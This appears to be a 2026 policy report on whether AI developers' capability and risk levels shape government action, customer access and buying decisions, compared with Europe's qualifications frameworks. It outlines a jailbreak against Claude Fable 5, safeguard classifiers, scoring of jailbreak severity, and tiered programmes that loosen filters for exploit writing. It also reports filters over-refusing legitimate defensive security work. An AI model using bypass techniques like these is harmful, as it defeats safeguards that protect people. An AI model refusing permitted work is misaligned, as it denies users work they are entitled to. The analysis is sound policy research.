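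The order may also have reduced what the public learns from government tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models before release and has published findings. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report, based on unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies implement the order.

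### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The federal government first restricted a released model ten days after the order, and it did not use the order's process. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for defensive security work.

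On the afternoon of 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model in the United States or abroad. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

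Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg's account of his letter, carried by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He cited two legal grounds, neither of which depends on a model's capability level. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that one lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an export will end up with the military-intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia.

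Both grounds were weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the military-intelligence rule applies to a defined set of countries, while the letter covered foreign nationals from every country. Mayer Brown notes that the department had issued three opinions between 2009 and 2014 stating that using cloud software remotely is not an export. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the directive struck down.

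Accounts of what prompted the letter differ. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same day, said the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The technique was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and the demonstration Anthropic reviewed had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. On 30 June Anthropic identified the source as a report by Amazon researchers. It acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but said that every other model it tested could do the same, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5.

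Mayer Brown, relying on public reporting, describes a much worse problem than Anthropic does, a bypass that gave unrestricted access to the model's ability to find unknown flaws and write working exploits. Anthropic's account is more specific, but Anthropic had the most to gain from making the problem look small.

On either account, the concern was that a safeguard had failed. Amazon's discovery did not change how capable Fable 5 was, so a cyber threshold in Anthropic's policy would not have helped officials much.

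When the department lifted some of the controls, it seems to have cared most about who would be using the model. On 26 June it dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 at a list of approved organisations, while Fable 5 stayed restricted, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first. Lutnick had considered "diversion risks" and found appropriate safeguards in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A scheme based on capability would have treated the two versions alike, since they are the same model underneath.

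The US government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after the first letter. According to Cybersecurity News (2026), Lutnick based this decision on Anthropic's commitments to report security risks and to work with the government on how it releases models, and he reserved the right to bring the controls back. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flagged more harmless programming work.

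According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards whose failure seems to have prompted the letter. Their judgement may have helped to end the restriction, but it is unlikely to have justified imposing it.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol

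On the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 would go first to a "small group of trusted partners". It had shown officials what the models could do and was limiting the release at their request. Mayer Brown quotes the announcement without naming the company, and says the developer called the limited release a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on the framework under the executive order.

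Accounts differ on how much control the government had. OpenAI said that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government", which may mean only that officials received a list of names. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes the recipients as vetted by the federal government and says that OpenAI acted under pressure. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) also refers to vetted partners. In either case, officials obtained much of what the order's framework was supposed to provide, about five weeks before it was due.

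This case is a fairer test of whether officials use developers' levels, because OpenAI had given GPT-5.6 Sol a cyber level of High. But the rating alone can't explain the restriction in June, since OpenAI had given GPT-5.3-Codex, also rated High, a general release in February. The difference may have been the newer model's greater ability, or officials may have become more nervous after Mythos. OpenAI attributed the limited release to the government's request and did not present it as a requirement of its own framework.

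### What officials cited

The table sets out the public grounds for each step, including designation under the order.

| Action | Public grounds | Developer's level cited? | Government test cited? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence requirement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | Export law, with no details of the concern | No | No |
| Partial return of Mythos 5, 26 June | Diversion risk and adequate safeguards | None reported | An evaluation of diversion risk |
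| Limited release of GPT-5.6, 26 June | A government request, as reported by OpenAI | None reported | A preview for officials, with no published results |
| End of controls on both Anthropic models, 30 June | Anthropic's commitments and a new look at diversion risk | None reported | An evaluation of diversion risk |
| Naming a covered frontier model | The order's classified benchmark | Not part of the process | Yes, but classified |

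No government is known to have based any of these actions on a developer's level. Officials may have discussed levels in private, and OpenAI's preview could well have included its High rating. But none of these cases clearly counts as use under the four-question test.

Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. As described, these apply to a company whatever level its models have reached. An auditor might check whether the company followed its own framework, which could involve levels, but the accord is voluntary.

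### Why test results don't translate into levels

Governments test some frontier models themselves, which could help them check developers' levels. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to AI Law Wiki (2026), and Anthropic had worked with US agencies on such tests for nearly two years. The UK government's AI Security Institute also tests frontier models. Before Anthropic released Fable 5, the institute, the US government, private firms and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to break the model's safeguards. According to Anthropic, nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities.

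That result can't be converted into a capability level such as High, Critical or CB-1, because the testers measured the model's safeguards rather than its capabilities. A model could do well or badly on such a test regardless of how dangerous its capabilities are. An official could combine the test result with a capability level if a framework specified how strong the safeguards must be at each level, but the twelve companies' frameworks set no measurable targets for this.

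Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for scoring the severity of a jailbreak. It has four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic argues that without an agreed standard, governments have no basis for deciding when to act.

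Amazon's technique shows how the scale might work. On Anthropic's account, it would score low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same things, and low on the second, because it exposed only one kind of behaviour. It would probably score higher on the last two, because asking a model to read some code and fix the flaws takes little skill, and plenty of people might think of it. The overall severity would therefore depend on how the four scores are combined, which the June proposal left open. Fable 5 would have stayed online if a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools always counts as minor, but it might not have if the scores are averaged.

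Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security. It did not tie this promise to the thresholds in its own policy.

### Whether officials need a measure of their own

Officials have good reasons not to depend on developers' levels, which companies assign to their own products and define differently. An official who waited for Anthropic to declare a dangerous cyber level before acting would never have acted. In *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way written shortly before the order, Sexton (2026) argued that the federal government should have the power to define dangerous capabilities because only it can set one standard across state borders. He also expects compute thresholds to become less useful, citing a projection that 239 models will have passed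 10^26 operations by 2030. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* describes the government benchmark as the foundation that a workable mandatory system would need, although the order rules out creating such a system.

There are reasons to keep the benchmark questions and related intelligence secret, but they don't explain why the government can't describe the threshold in general terms. Models can pick up published test questions in training, as OpenAI suspected of Astra, and the NSA may know things about foreign attackers that bear on how much a new model would help them.

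Critics on both sides of American politics have objected to the secrecy. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) objects that outsiders won't know the criteria, the companies covered or the reasons for any result. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes the framework as "voluntary" in name only. That seems fair after June, since a company that saw a rival lose its best models for over two weeks is unlikely to treat a request from the same government as optional. The order's promise not to create a licence covers only its section on frontier models. It leaves agencies' other legal powers in place, and the Commerce Department used those to require Anthropic to get a licence.

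Some critics see the Fable 5 decision as a sign that agreed thresholds don't matter. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls it "entirely arbitrary" because it followed no formal testing or agreed thresholds, and adds that the administration's poor relations with Anthropic make the motive hard to judge. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a clear statutory process, but argued that withdrawing models over any narrow jailbreak would essentially halt new releases across the industry. If officials can withdraw a model on those grounds at any time, its developer gains little protection from classifying it carefully.

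Published levels still have a use, since OpenAI's levels determine which safeguards it applies, whatever the Commerce Department does. Any government would also want some power to act at short notice, because a serious bypass can turn up after release in a model at any level. But case-by-case action leaves a model's users without warning. A bank that had built its security testing on Fable 5 would have lost access to the model on a Friday evening, and it could not have learned from any published level that this might happen.

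Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could restore some of that warning by adding an entry to its list of controlled technologies, once it has worked out which technical features of a model concern it. Every developer would then know which features are subject to control. The entry would set a government level for all companies and be more useful to outsiders than a classified benchmark. But it would rest on the same disputed law as the June letter, so a court or Congress might first have to decide whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it.

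## Whether buyers, insurers and investors use the levels

A customer can treat a developer's level as a reason to choose or reject a model, like the bank with the isolated network. The developer can also use the level to decide who gets the model and with what restrictions, and the customer has to accept the result even if it has never heard of the level. There is good evidence that developers restrict access and that OpenAI's levels play some part in this, but very little evidence that customers choose models by level.

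That second finding is weak because the evidence about customers' own requirements comes from one buyer, the US federal government. The evidence doesn't cover insurance policies, investor disclosures, bank supervisors' guidance, tender documents, purchasing questionnaires, surveys of buyers or cloud marketplaces, any of which might mention a developer's level.

### What the US government asks of its suppliers

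The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the federal government's purchasing, drafted a contract clause on AI in March 2026 and revised it in June. The June notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), invited comments until 3 August and left open whether a formal rule would follow.

The clause would apply when a large language model processes government data, with exceptions for incidental uses. According to PubK Group, a federal contracting news service, the government would own its data and any custom development, and suppliers could not train models on that data. Suppliers would also have to report incidents within 72 hours and reduce the risk of foreign control. None of these requirements depends on a capability or risk level.

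The clause would still give the government a way to ask about levels. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) explains that the clause's duties pass down the supply chain to model developers that have no contract with the government. An agency that buys a chatbot from a reseller could therefore place obligations on OpenAI or Anthropic. The agency could also ask for a level in the tender for a particular system, whatever the standard clause contains.

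The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), defined "American AI Systems" by where a company develops and produces them, and did not include a capability test either. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the draft would also have given the government a licence to use a contractor's system "for any lawful Government purpose", but GSA dropped that licence in June.

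Anthropic had already lost its federal customers in a dispute over similar words. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* reports that all federal agencies were ordered to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company fell out with the Department of Defense, which had reportedly insisted on using the model for "all lawful purposes". Here a very large buyer rejected a frontier developer over its terms of use. The buyer wanted fewer limits on the model, so it probably wasn't objecting to a high risk level.

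Tam's advice to private companies also does not depend on the level a developer has assigned to its model. Tam recommends that companies check their contracts with AI developers for safety and reporting duties, restrict what AI systems may do, and have a way to suspend them.

### How a High rating becomes an identity check

A model's level can affect how customers are able to use it. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol High in cybersecurity, which obliged the company to add safeguards, including filters that screen security-related requests. But a request to exploit a flaw looks much the same whether it comes from a defender or an attacker, and OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) acknowledges that the filters can block legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates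 across frontier models.

OpenAI checks who is asking for help with security work under its Daybreak programme, which has two tiers. Daybreak Blue relaxes the filters on some general-purpose models for approved defensive work. Daybreak Red also offers models that OpenAI has trained specifically for security work, including writing exploits.

OpenAI sets out the process on the programme's help page. An individual who wants Blue needs to:

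1. be at least 18 and have a paid plan;
2. set up stronger account security, including a physical security key;
3. verify their identity;
4. register the key for Daybreak and wait for a decision.

Neither completing these steps nor signing a commercial contract guarantees approval. Only organisations can apply for Red. Approved customers have to switch Daybreak on and may not build it into products for their own customers.

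OpenAI rates both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber High and below Critical, but the two models differ widely in how often they carry out advanced requests, such as chaining exploits together or bypassing a login. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of these requests with its normal filters and 2.0 per cent under Blue, because the model itself still refuses when the filters are gone. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available under Red, completed 95.0 per cent. A buyer who compared only the ratings would miss this difference.

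The Critical level seems to bring tighter conditions on access. Every organisation with Red access is eligible for GPT-5.6-Cyber, but GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI rated Critical, requires separate approval, and its users must send requests from approved internet addresses. GPT-6 Astra, also rated Critical, keeps its standard safeguards for Blue customers, while GPT-5.6 Sol does not. This is some evidence that the level affects who gets access, but it could also reflect ordinary caution with newer and stronger models. OpenAI says it is working on extending Astra's reduced refusals to Blue customers, which would widen access without any change in the rating.

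The only figures on the size of OpenAI's programme are rough and predate Daybreak's two tiers. TestingCatalog's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for GPT-5.4-Cyber* reported that in April the company was expanding the programme from a limited pilot to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams.

### Anthropic's similar programme without a cyber level

Anthropic has built much the same arrangement, called Project Glasswing, although the company's policy contains no threshold for cyber attacks. The project began in April with launch partners such as Apple, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic gave access to more than 40 other organisations. In June it added about 150 more, in over 15 countries. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic chose organisations whose software could cause a catastrophe if attacked. It estimated that, for most partners,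 a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the new total at about 200 groups. Organisations had spent two months lobbying for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Anthropic didn't publish the June list, but SecurityWeek reported that several newcomers, including Hitachi and BT, had announced their own membership.

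On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had given vetted security teams reduced safeguards on less powerful models. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) gives the eligibility rules. The table compares these tiers with OpenAI's.

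| Tier | Who can get it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Defensive work with fewer refusals on some general models |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Authorised attack testing and exploit development, with specialised models |
| Anthropic: Defense | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, and researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Investigating incidents, analysing malware and confirming flaws |
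| Anthropic: Red Team | Organisations' own attack-testing teams, and security testing firms | Authorised penetration tests and simulated attacks as well |
| Anthropic: Specialized | A small group authorised to test systems such as power grids and flight controls | The fewest restrictions |

Anthropic aims to answer Defense applications within a few days, while Red Team reviews may take weeks. It reviews Specialized applicants together with the US government. Red Team customers also need business verification, phishing-resistant sign-in and a Team or Enterprise subscription, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*.

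At Anthropic, as at OpenAI, a customer's tier largely determines what the product will do. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten multistage hacking challenges and let it try each one five times. The safeguards for customers without special access stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Those for the Defense tier stopped 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Those for the Red Team tier stopped none, and the model completed 34. The challenges were attacks, and Defense customers apply for other kinds of work, so that tier may still be useful to them.

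In announcing the June expansion, Anthropic wrote that it had learned from Glasswing how to respond "when models cross important capability thresholds", though it had no formal threshold for Mythos to cross. If Anthropic created a vetting programme without a cyber rating, OpenAI might have created its own even without its level, which makes the evidence from OpenAI harder to interpret. OpenAI did set its level first, and its written framework then required it to add safeguards, so its filters probably count as use of the level. The level had less influence on the rules about which customers can get past the filters, because the framework doesn't specify them.

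A seller might also restrict a model for commercial reasons. Mondaq points out that sellers used to keep their best models for premium customers. But SecurityWeek listed the same price for the public Claude Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5, which is some evidence against that motive here.

Some customers benefit from a restricted model without using it directly. Since August, Enterprise customers have been able to scan their code with Mythos 5 through a product called Claude Security. They receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes, but can't instruct Mythos to write an exploit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour comes from direct access, and says that partners are building Mythos into their own security products in the same way. So a hospital could depend on a restricted model inside software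 it bought from another company, without being vetted itself.

### Access for biologists

OpenAI also screens organisations that want to use its models for biology research. In April it offered GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences research, to "qualified customers" that included Amgen, Moderna and the Allen Institute. According to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026), customers had to be doing legitimate research, working to improve human health, and maintaining strong security and governance. OpenAI has a separate tier for organisations that want to use its ordinary models for biology. Applicants describe their organisation and what they plan to do in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*.

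Anthropic's Fable models block professional questions about biology and drug development. When Anthropic published *Expanding support for scientists*, researchers in these fields could use only its Opus-class models while it set up an access programme with the US government. Vetted life scientists can now apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, which has the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2.

The CB levels would not have helped a drug company predict which models its biologists could use. Anthropic judged that Opus 5 and Mythos 5 both fell short of CB-2, yet it let biologists use the Opus models for their work and blocked them on Fable. The drug company would have learned more by asking each model a routine biology question.

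### What buyers want to know

A cyber or biology level describes the harm someone could do with a model if nothing stopped them. A model could be rated Critical in cybersecurity and still be poor at processing invoices. Most buyers want to know whether the model will do their work reliably, who pays if it makes an expensive mistake, and what happens to their data.

Developers seem to know that buyers care more about how well a model does their work than about its capability or risk level. Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives prices, data terms and results on 14 benchmarks, but no CB level. One benchmark tests the automation of business workflows, and on it Fable 5.2 scored 51.4 per cent and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 53.9. That comparison is much more useful for choosing an office assistant than either company's view of how well its model could help build a weapon. OpenAI's help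 page for Daybreak likewise lists which models customers can use with which safeguards, without mentioning High or Critical.

Safeguards can affect buyers' ordinary questions about data retention, because monitoring for misuse requires data. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default, which may be unacceptable to a company that needs its supplier to keep no data. Anthropic is preparing a system that stores the data in the customer's own infrastructure and runs automated monitoring there. Until that system is available, eligible security customers who already have a zero-retention arrangement can keep it. A buyer who rejected a Mythos model because of the 30-day retention would be reacting to a safeguard, possibly without asking why it existed.

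Security companies are an exception, since they may want the most dangerous model they can get. In a testimonial that OpenAI published, an executive at the security firm SpecterOps said that GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had not resolved after weeks of intermittent effort. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, though Punto Informatico notes that the figure came from only 33 organisations. Such customers appear to care about the ability itself, since they rushed to get Mythos without any cyber rating, though a Critical rating could work as an advertisement to them.

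Admission to an access programme may become a more visible label than a model's capability or risk level. In *Secure.com Joins Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program*, a security company tells its customers that Anthropic's vetting is "an independent read on how we operate". This overstates the vetting's independence, because Anthropic is the company's supplier. The vetting also doesn't establish that Secure.com's product works. Anthropic asks applicants for identity details, a description of their security work and a declaration about their security controls, according to its *Cyber Verification Program*.

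### What insurers and investors would need

An insurer has to estimate how often customers will make claims and how much those claims will cost. A capability level helps only a little, because it leaves out safeguards and the customer's circumstances. Suppose two companies use the same model, rated Critical. One lets it read code on an isolated network, and the other lets it approve payments. An insurer would be wrong to charge them the same premium because of the rating. A risk level that accounted for safeguards would be better, but the insurer would still need to know what the customer allowed the model to do.

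Investors in a developer have a more direct reason to pay attention to the levels, because a higher level can mean delays, more spending on monitoring and fewer eligible customers, as it did with Astra. Anthropic's stock-market listing in November makes its filings an obvious place to look for this reasoning. Investors in a company that uses a developer's models would probably care much less about the developer's level than about how heavily the company depends on that developer.

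### Why some buyers should ask anyway

Organisations that attackers might target have the strongest reason to pay attention to levels, whatever they buy. A bank can be attacked with Astra even if it has never been an OpenAI customer. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. A Critical rating is therefore useful to the bank as a warning to fix its software faster, and the bank should look at the ratings of every major model.

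Buyers that run a model with reduced safeguards take on risks that the developer would otherwise have handled. OpenAI advises Daybreak customers to keep their security work away from production systems and the open internet, to monitor the model's actions, and to specify which systems it may access. The bank's rule about isolated networks resembles this advice. Because the same rating covers such different products, the rule would work better if the bank based it on which safeguards it had switched off and which permissions it had granted.

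Customers can also lose a model suddenly. After the US government lifted its controls on Fable 5, Anthropic still had to restore access through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. DIGIT reported that the company was also still working with officials to restore Mythos 5 to more domestic and international partners. How long a customer waited depended on its location and the service it bought through. The levels cover neither factor, so a customer would have done better to ask about notice periods and keep a second model ready.

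OpenAI has announced that it will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on 1 February 2027, which gives customers time to move. Customers can also lose access by upgrading. GPT-6 Sol has reduced refusals under Blue, but GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol offer this only under Red, so a security team with Blue access could find a newer model refusing work that the old one accepted. If OpenAI published each model's rating beside its access rules, customers could see whether a higher level caused a restriction and might anticipate the next one.

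### Proposals to tie access to levels

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes stating explicitly which customers may use models at each level. It argues that existing frameworks set out what developers should do as capability rises, but give little guidance about who should have the resulting models. Under its three-tier scheme, anyone could use deliberately limited models for learning, researchers and businesses would register to use stronger ones, and only vetted organisations could use models at or near the frontier.

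Assessors would rate each system on its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its intended use and demonstrated safety, and assign it the highest tier that any of these indicated. For example, a moderately capable model sold for controlling a power grid would be in the middle tier based on capability alone, but its use in critical infrastructure would move it to the top tier. The same model sold as a coding assistant could stay in the middle tier.

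This would suit buyers better than a capability level alone, because the tier would reflect what they planned to do with the model. But it is hard to see how the ban on public downloads of top-tier models would apply if someone used a weak model for grid control after its developer had published the weights. Toh and Jain recognise that open weights let organisations run models privately on their own machines, which a grid operator may have good security reasons to prefer.

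They want independent bodies such as national AI safety institutes to define the tiers and oversee access. Developers now decide, using criteria that rely heavily on judgement. OpenAI considers, among other things, an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which seems likely to favour large and well-known firms. A public body could publish more specific criteria and apply them to every developer, so a small security company would not have to satisfy OpenAI and Anthropic separately. Buyers would then have to pay attention to levels, because a model's tier would determine whether they could legally use it.

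## How far qualifications frameworks are used after they are adopted

There is no known count of the banks, insurers or agencies that use AI developers' levels, but there is a rough count of who uses the levels in education. Nearly every country in Europe has adopted a qualifications framework, which sorts certificates and degrees into levels, and every two years an EU agency collects reports on who uses it. The reports have serious weaknesses, but they allow a first estimate of the gap between adoption and use.

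### How a qualification gets its level

A qualifications framework starts with level descriptors, which are statements of what a person at each level knows and can do. The European Qualifications Framework, which the EU set up in 2008, has eight levels. Its descriptors cover knowledge, skills, and responsibility and autonomy. Because they refer to learning outcomes, meaning what someone knows, understands and can do at the end of a course, a trade certificate and a university degree can be ranked on the same scale. A capability threshold for an AI model likewise depends on what the model can do, regardless of how the company trained it.

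Someone then has to assign each qualification a level by comparing its learning outcomes with the descriptors and picking the closest match. In some countries, independent experts or committees of educators, employers and unions help decide. Germany agreed in 2017 to put the Abitur, the school-leaving certificate that gives access to university, at level 4, according to Pevec Grm and Bjørnåvold's *Do national qualifications frameworks make a difference* (2017). Training companies outside the formal education system usually have to apply for a level. Some countries charge them between €1,000 and €4,000, according to the European Commission's *Evaluation of the Council Recommendation of 22 May 2017* (2024).

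The last step links the national levels to the European ones. A country writes a report that matches each of its levels to one of the eight European levels, and the report is endorsed by an advisory group of participating countries, EU bodies and other interested organisations. Suppose a country has ten levels, and its report matches national levels 7 and 8 to European level 6. If someone with a national level 8 certificate applies for a job abroad, the employer can look up the European level and find a familiar qualification at that level. The European Commission calls this a "translation grid".

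AI developers have no common set of levels like this, so buyers have to compare the companies' definitions themselves. If common levels were enough to get outsiders to use a scheme, we would expect European employers to be using the European qualifications framework.

### What Cedefop's survey found

The European Centre for the Development of Vocational Training (Cedefop), the EU agency that tracks these frameworks, surveyed the participating countries in 2024 and published the results in 2025. Forty-one countries take part in the European process: the 27 EU members, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway, Switzerland, nine candidates for EU membership, and Kosovo. *Making qualifications and skills more visible* draws on 42 reports from 40 of them. Belgium supplied three, one for each of its language communities, and there was none for Ukraine.

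By then, 37 of the 41 countries had linked their levels to the European ones. The table compares this with the number that reported each kind of use.

| What the country reported | Countries | Share of 41 | Gap from the 37 that had linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the framework to recognise foreign qualifications | 34 | 83% | 7 points |
| Using it to ensure or improve the quality of qualifications | 30 | 73% | 17 points |
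| Use of the levels in job advertisements or recruitment | 18 | 44% | 46 points |

The gap between adoption and use is small for work that public bodies do and large for work that employers do. But even the high figures cover very different kinds of use. For example, a recognition authority decides what a foreign diploma is worth, and it can compare the diploma's learning outcomes with the national descriptors. Of 34 countries, five require the use of the framework by law or regulation, 16 use it extensively, seven use it only as an additional source of information, and six are in none of these groups. In the seven countries that use it only as an additional source, an official could well read the level, mention it in the decision and reach the same result as without it.

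Evidence of use in the strict sense is better for quality control. In Malta, a further or higher education programme must have a level before it can get accreditation. In Estonia, assessors check whether a programme's intended outcomes match its level, so a course listed at level 6 but taught at level 5 could fail the check. In both countries the requirement was stated in advance, and the level can change the decision.

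Estonia also has a clear case of a framework changing policy. When officials sorted all the country's qualifications by level, they found no initial qualification at level 5. According to Pevec Grm and Bjørnåvold, the government consulted interested groups and then passed a law in 2013 creating vocational qualifications at that level. The gap would have been much harder to see without the levels. However, it was education officials who noticed the gap and acted on it, and the change did not depend on employers using the levels.

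### The adoption gap in recruitment

Recruitment is the closest match to the bank choosing a model, because the employer is outside the education system and nobody obliges it to look at the level. Taking a link to the European framework as a sign of formal adoption, the gap is:

(37 ÷ 41) − (18 ÷ 41) = 90 per cent − 44 per cent = 46 percentage points

Ukraine, one of the four countries that had not linked their levels, sent no report. Excluding it from both shares changes the gap only slightly, to 47.5 points.

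A more serious problem is that the second share counts countries, while the intended users are employers. Cedefop counted any country that reported that the levels appear in job advertisements or recruitment, so a country where a few hundred employers mention a level counts as much as one where they all do. This could distort the result. If every country had the same number of employers, and employers used the levels only in the 18 countries that reported it, the gap would depend on how many employers in those 18 countries used them.

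| Employers using the levels in the 18 countries | Uptake among all employers | Adoption gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 44% | 46 points |
| 50% | 22% | 68 points |
| 25% | 11% | 79 points |
| 10% | 4% | 86 points |
| 5% | 2% | 88 points |

On these assumptions, the 46-point gap is right only if every employer in the 18 countries uses the levels, which is very unlikely. Cedefop warns against overemphasising the signs that companies use them, and describes this use as at an early stage in most countries. Some employers in the other 23 countries presumably use the levels too, which would narrow the gap a little. But if one employer in ten used them in each of the 41 countries, the gap would be 80 points.

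The answers also seem to come from the bodies that run the frameworks. Cedefop's *2026 Survey on implementation, use and impact of NQF/EQF* (2026), the questionnaire for the next round, requires respondents to list the events they organised and the leaflets they produced to promote their framework. They then rate, from very low to very high, how much companies, learners and other groups know about it. They may base this rating on "experiences (in your daily work) and/or available evidence". When they rate how much the framework is used, they name a source only if they have one. The 2024 questions may have differed, but people whose job is to promote a framework will mostly meet employers who have heard of it.

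Employers may also cite a level without using it. Suppose a company advertises for an accountant with "a bachelor's degree (level 6)". If it would have turned down anyone without a degree anyway, the level changed nothing. The level did matter if it led the company to interview someone with a level 6 vocational qualification whom it would otherwise have ignored. In either case, the advertisement would help to put the company's country among the 18.

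### Who knows about the levels

Employers need to know about a qualifications framework before they can deliberately use its levels. According to Cedefop, awareness of the national framework was high or very high among training providers in 27 countries, but low or moderate among workers and jobseekers in 24. Cedefop says awareness is also low or moderate among companies. Employers' associations and trade unions knew more, probably because many of them help to write the standards for vocational qualifications.

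Learners fell in between, with moderate awareness in 18 countries. They tend to find out about the levels from their certificates, although nine countries did not yet print levels on them. Awareness and use rise considerably where a government uses its framework to decide which courses to fund.

National evaluations provide a little evidence on employers. Studies in the Netherlands and Norway found that large companies were more aware of the framework than small and medium-sized ones. Since most companies are small, this is another reason to expect that a low share of employers use the levels. The share of vacancies for which employers use them could be higher, because a large company fills many posts, and jobseekers might care more about that figure. In Ireland, the students' union told researchers that the framework helped students move between courses and between countries, but this concerns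 admission to further study more than hiring.

Cedefop evidently regards awareness of qualifications frameworks as an unsolved problem. It wrote *The role of NQFs in the Union of Skills* as a background paper for a later workshop, and put how to improve awareness and use among learners, workers and companies at the top of the workshop's agenda.

### What researchers found in sixteen countries

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work and employment, commissioned the first large comparison of how qualifications frameworks operate in practice. Allais, who led the study, summarised its results in *National Qualifications Frameworks* (2010). By then over 100 countries were introducing or considering a framework, or taking part in a regional one, and there was very little research on whether frameworks worked.

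Five of the sixteen case studies covered the pioneers: Australia, New Zealand, Scotland, South Africa, and the vocational qualifications of England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Researchers wrote these five from existing literature. For the other eleven, which included Botswana, Mauritius, Mexico and Russia, they did fieldwork in two stages. They first collected official documents and interviewed key officials, then asked a wider group, including employer and union representatives, whether anyone used the framework and what it had changed.

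The main finding was little evidence that frameworks had achieved their goals. Most case studies produced no evidence that employers found qualifications easier to use than before. The researchers also found no data showing that frameworks had improved the match between what colleges taught and what employers needed. They asked the qualifications authorities, government agencies and industry bodies for such evidence, but none could supply it. Frameworks did better at helping learners move between educational institutions, though in some countries they may have made this harder.

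Scotland's framework did best of those compared. The national careers service used it, so it had real use among people who advise jobseekers, if not among employers themselves. The framework had fairly modest aims, and Allais thought it would be hard to copy because it grew out of a long series of gradual reforms that began in the 1980s and because Scotland's educational institutions were relatively strong.

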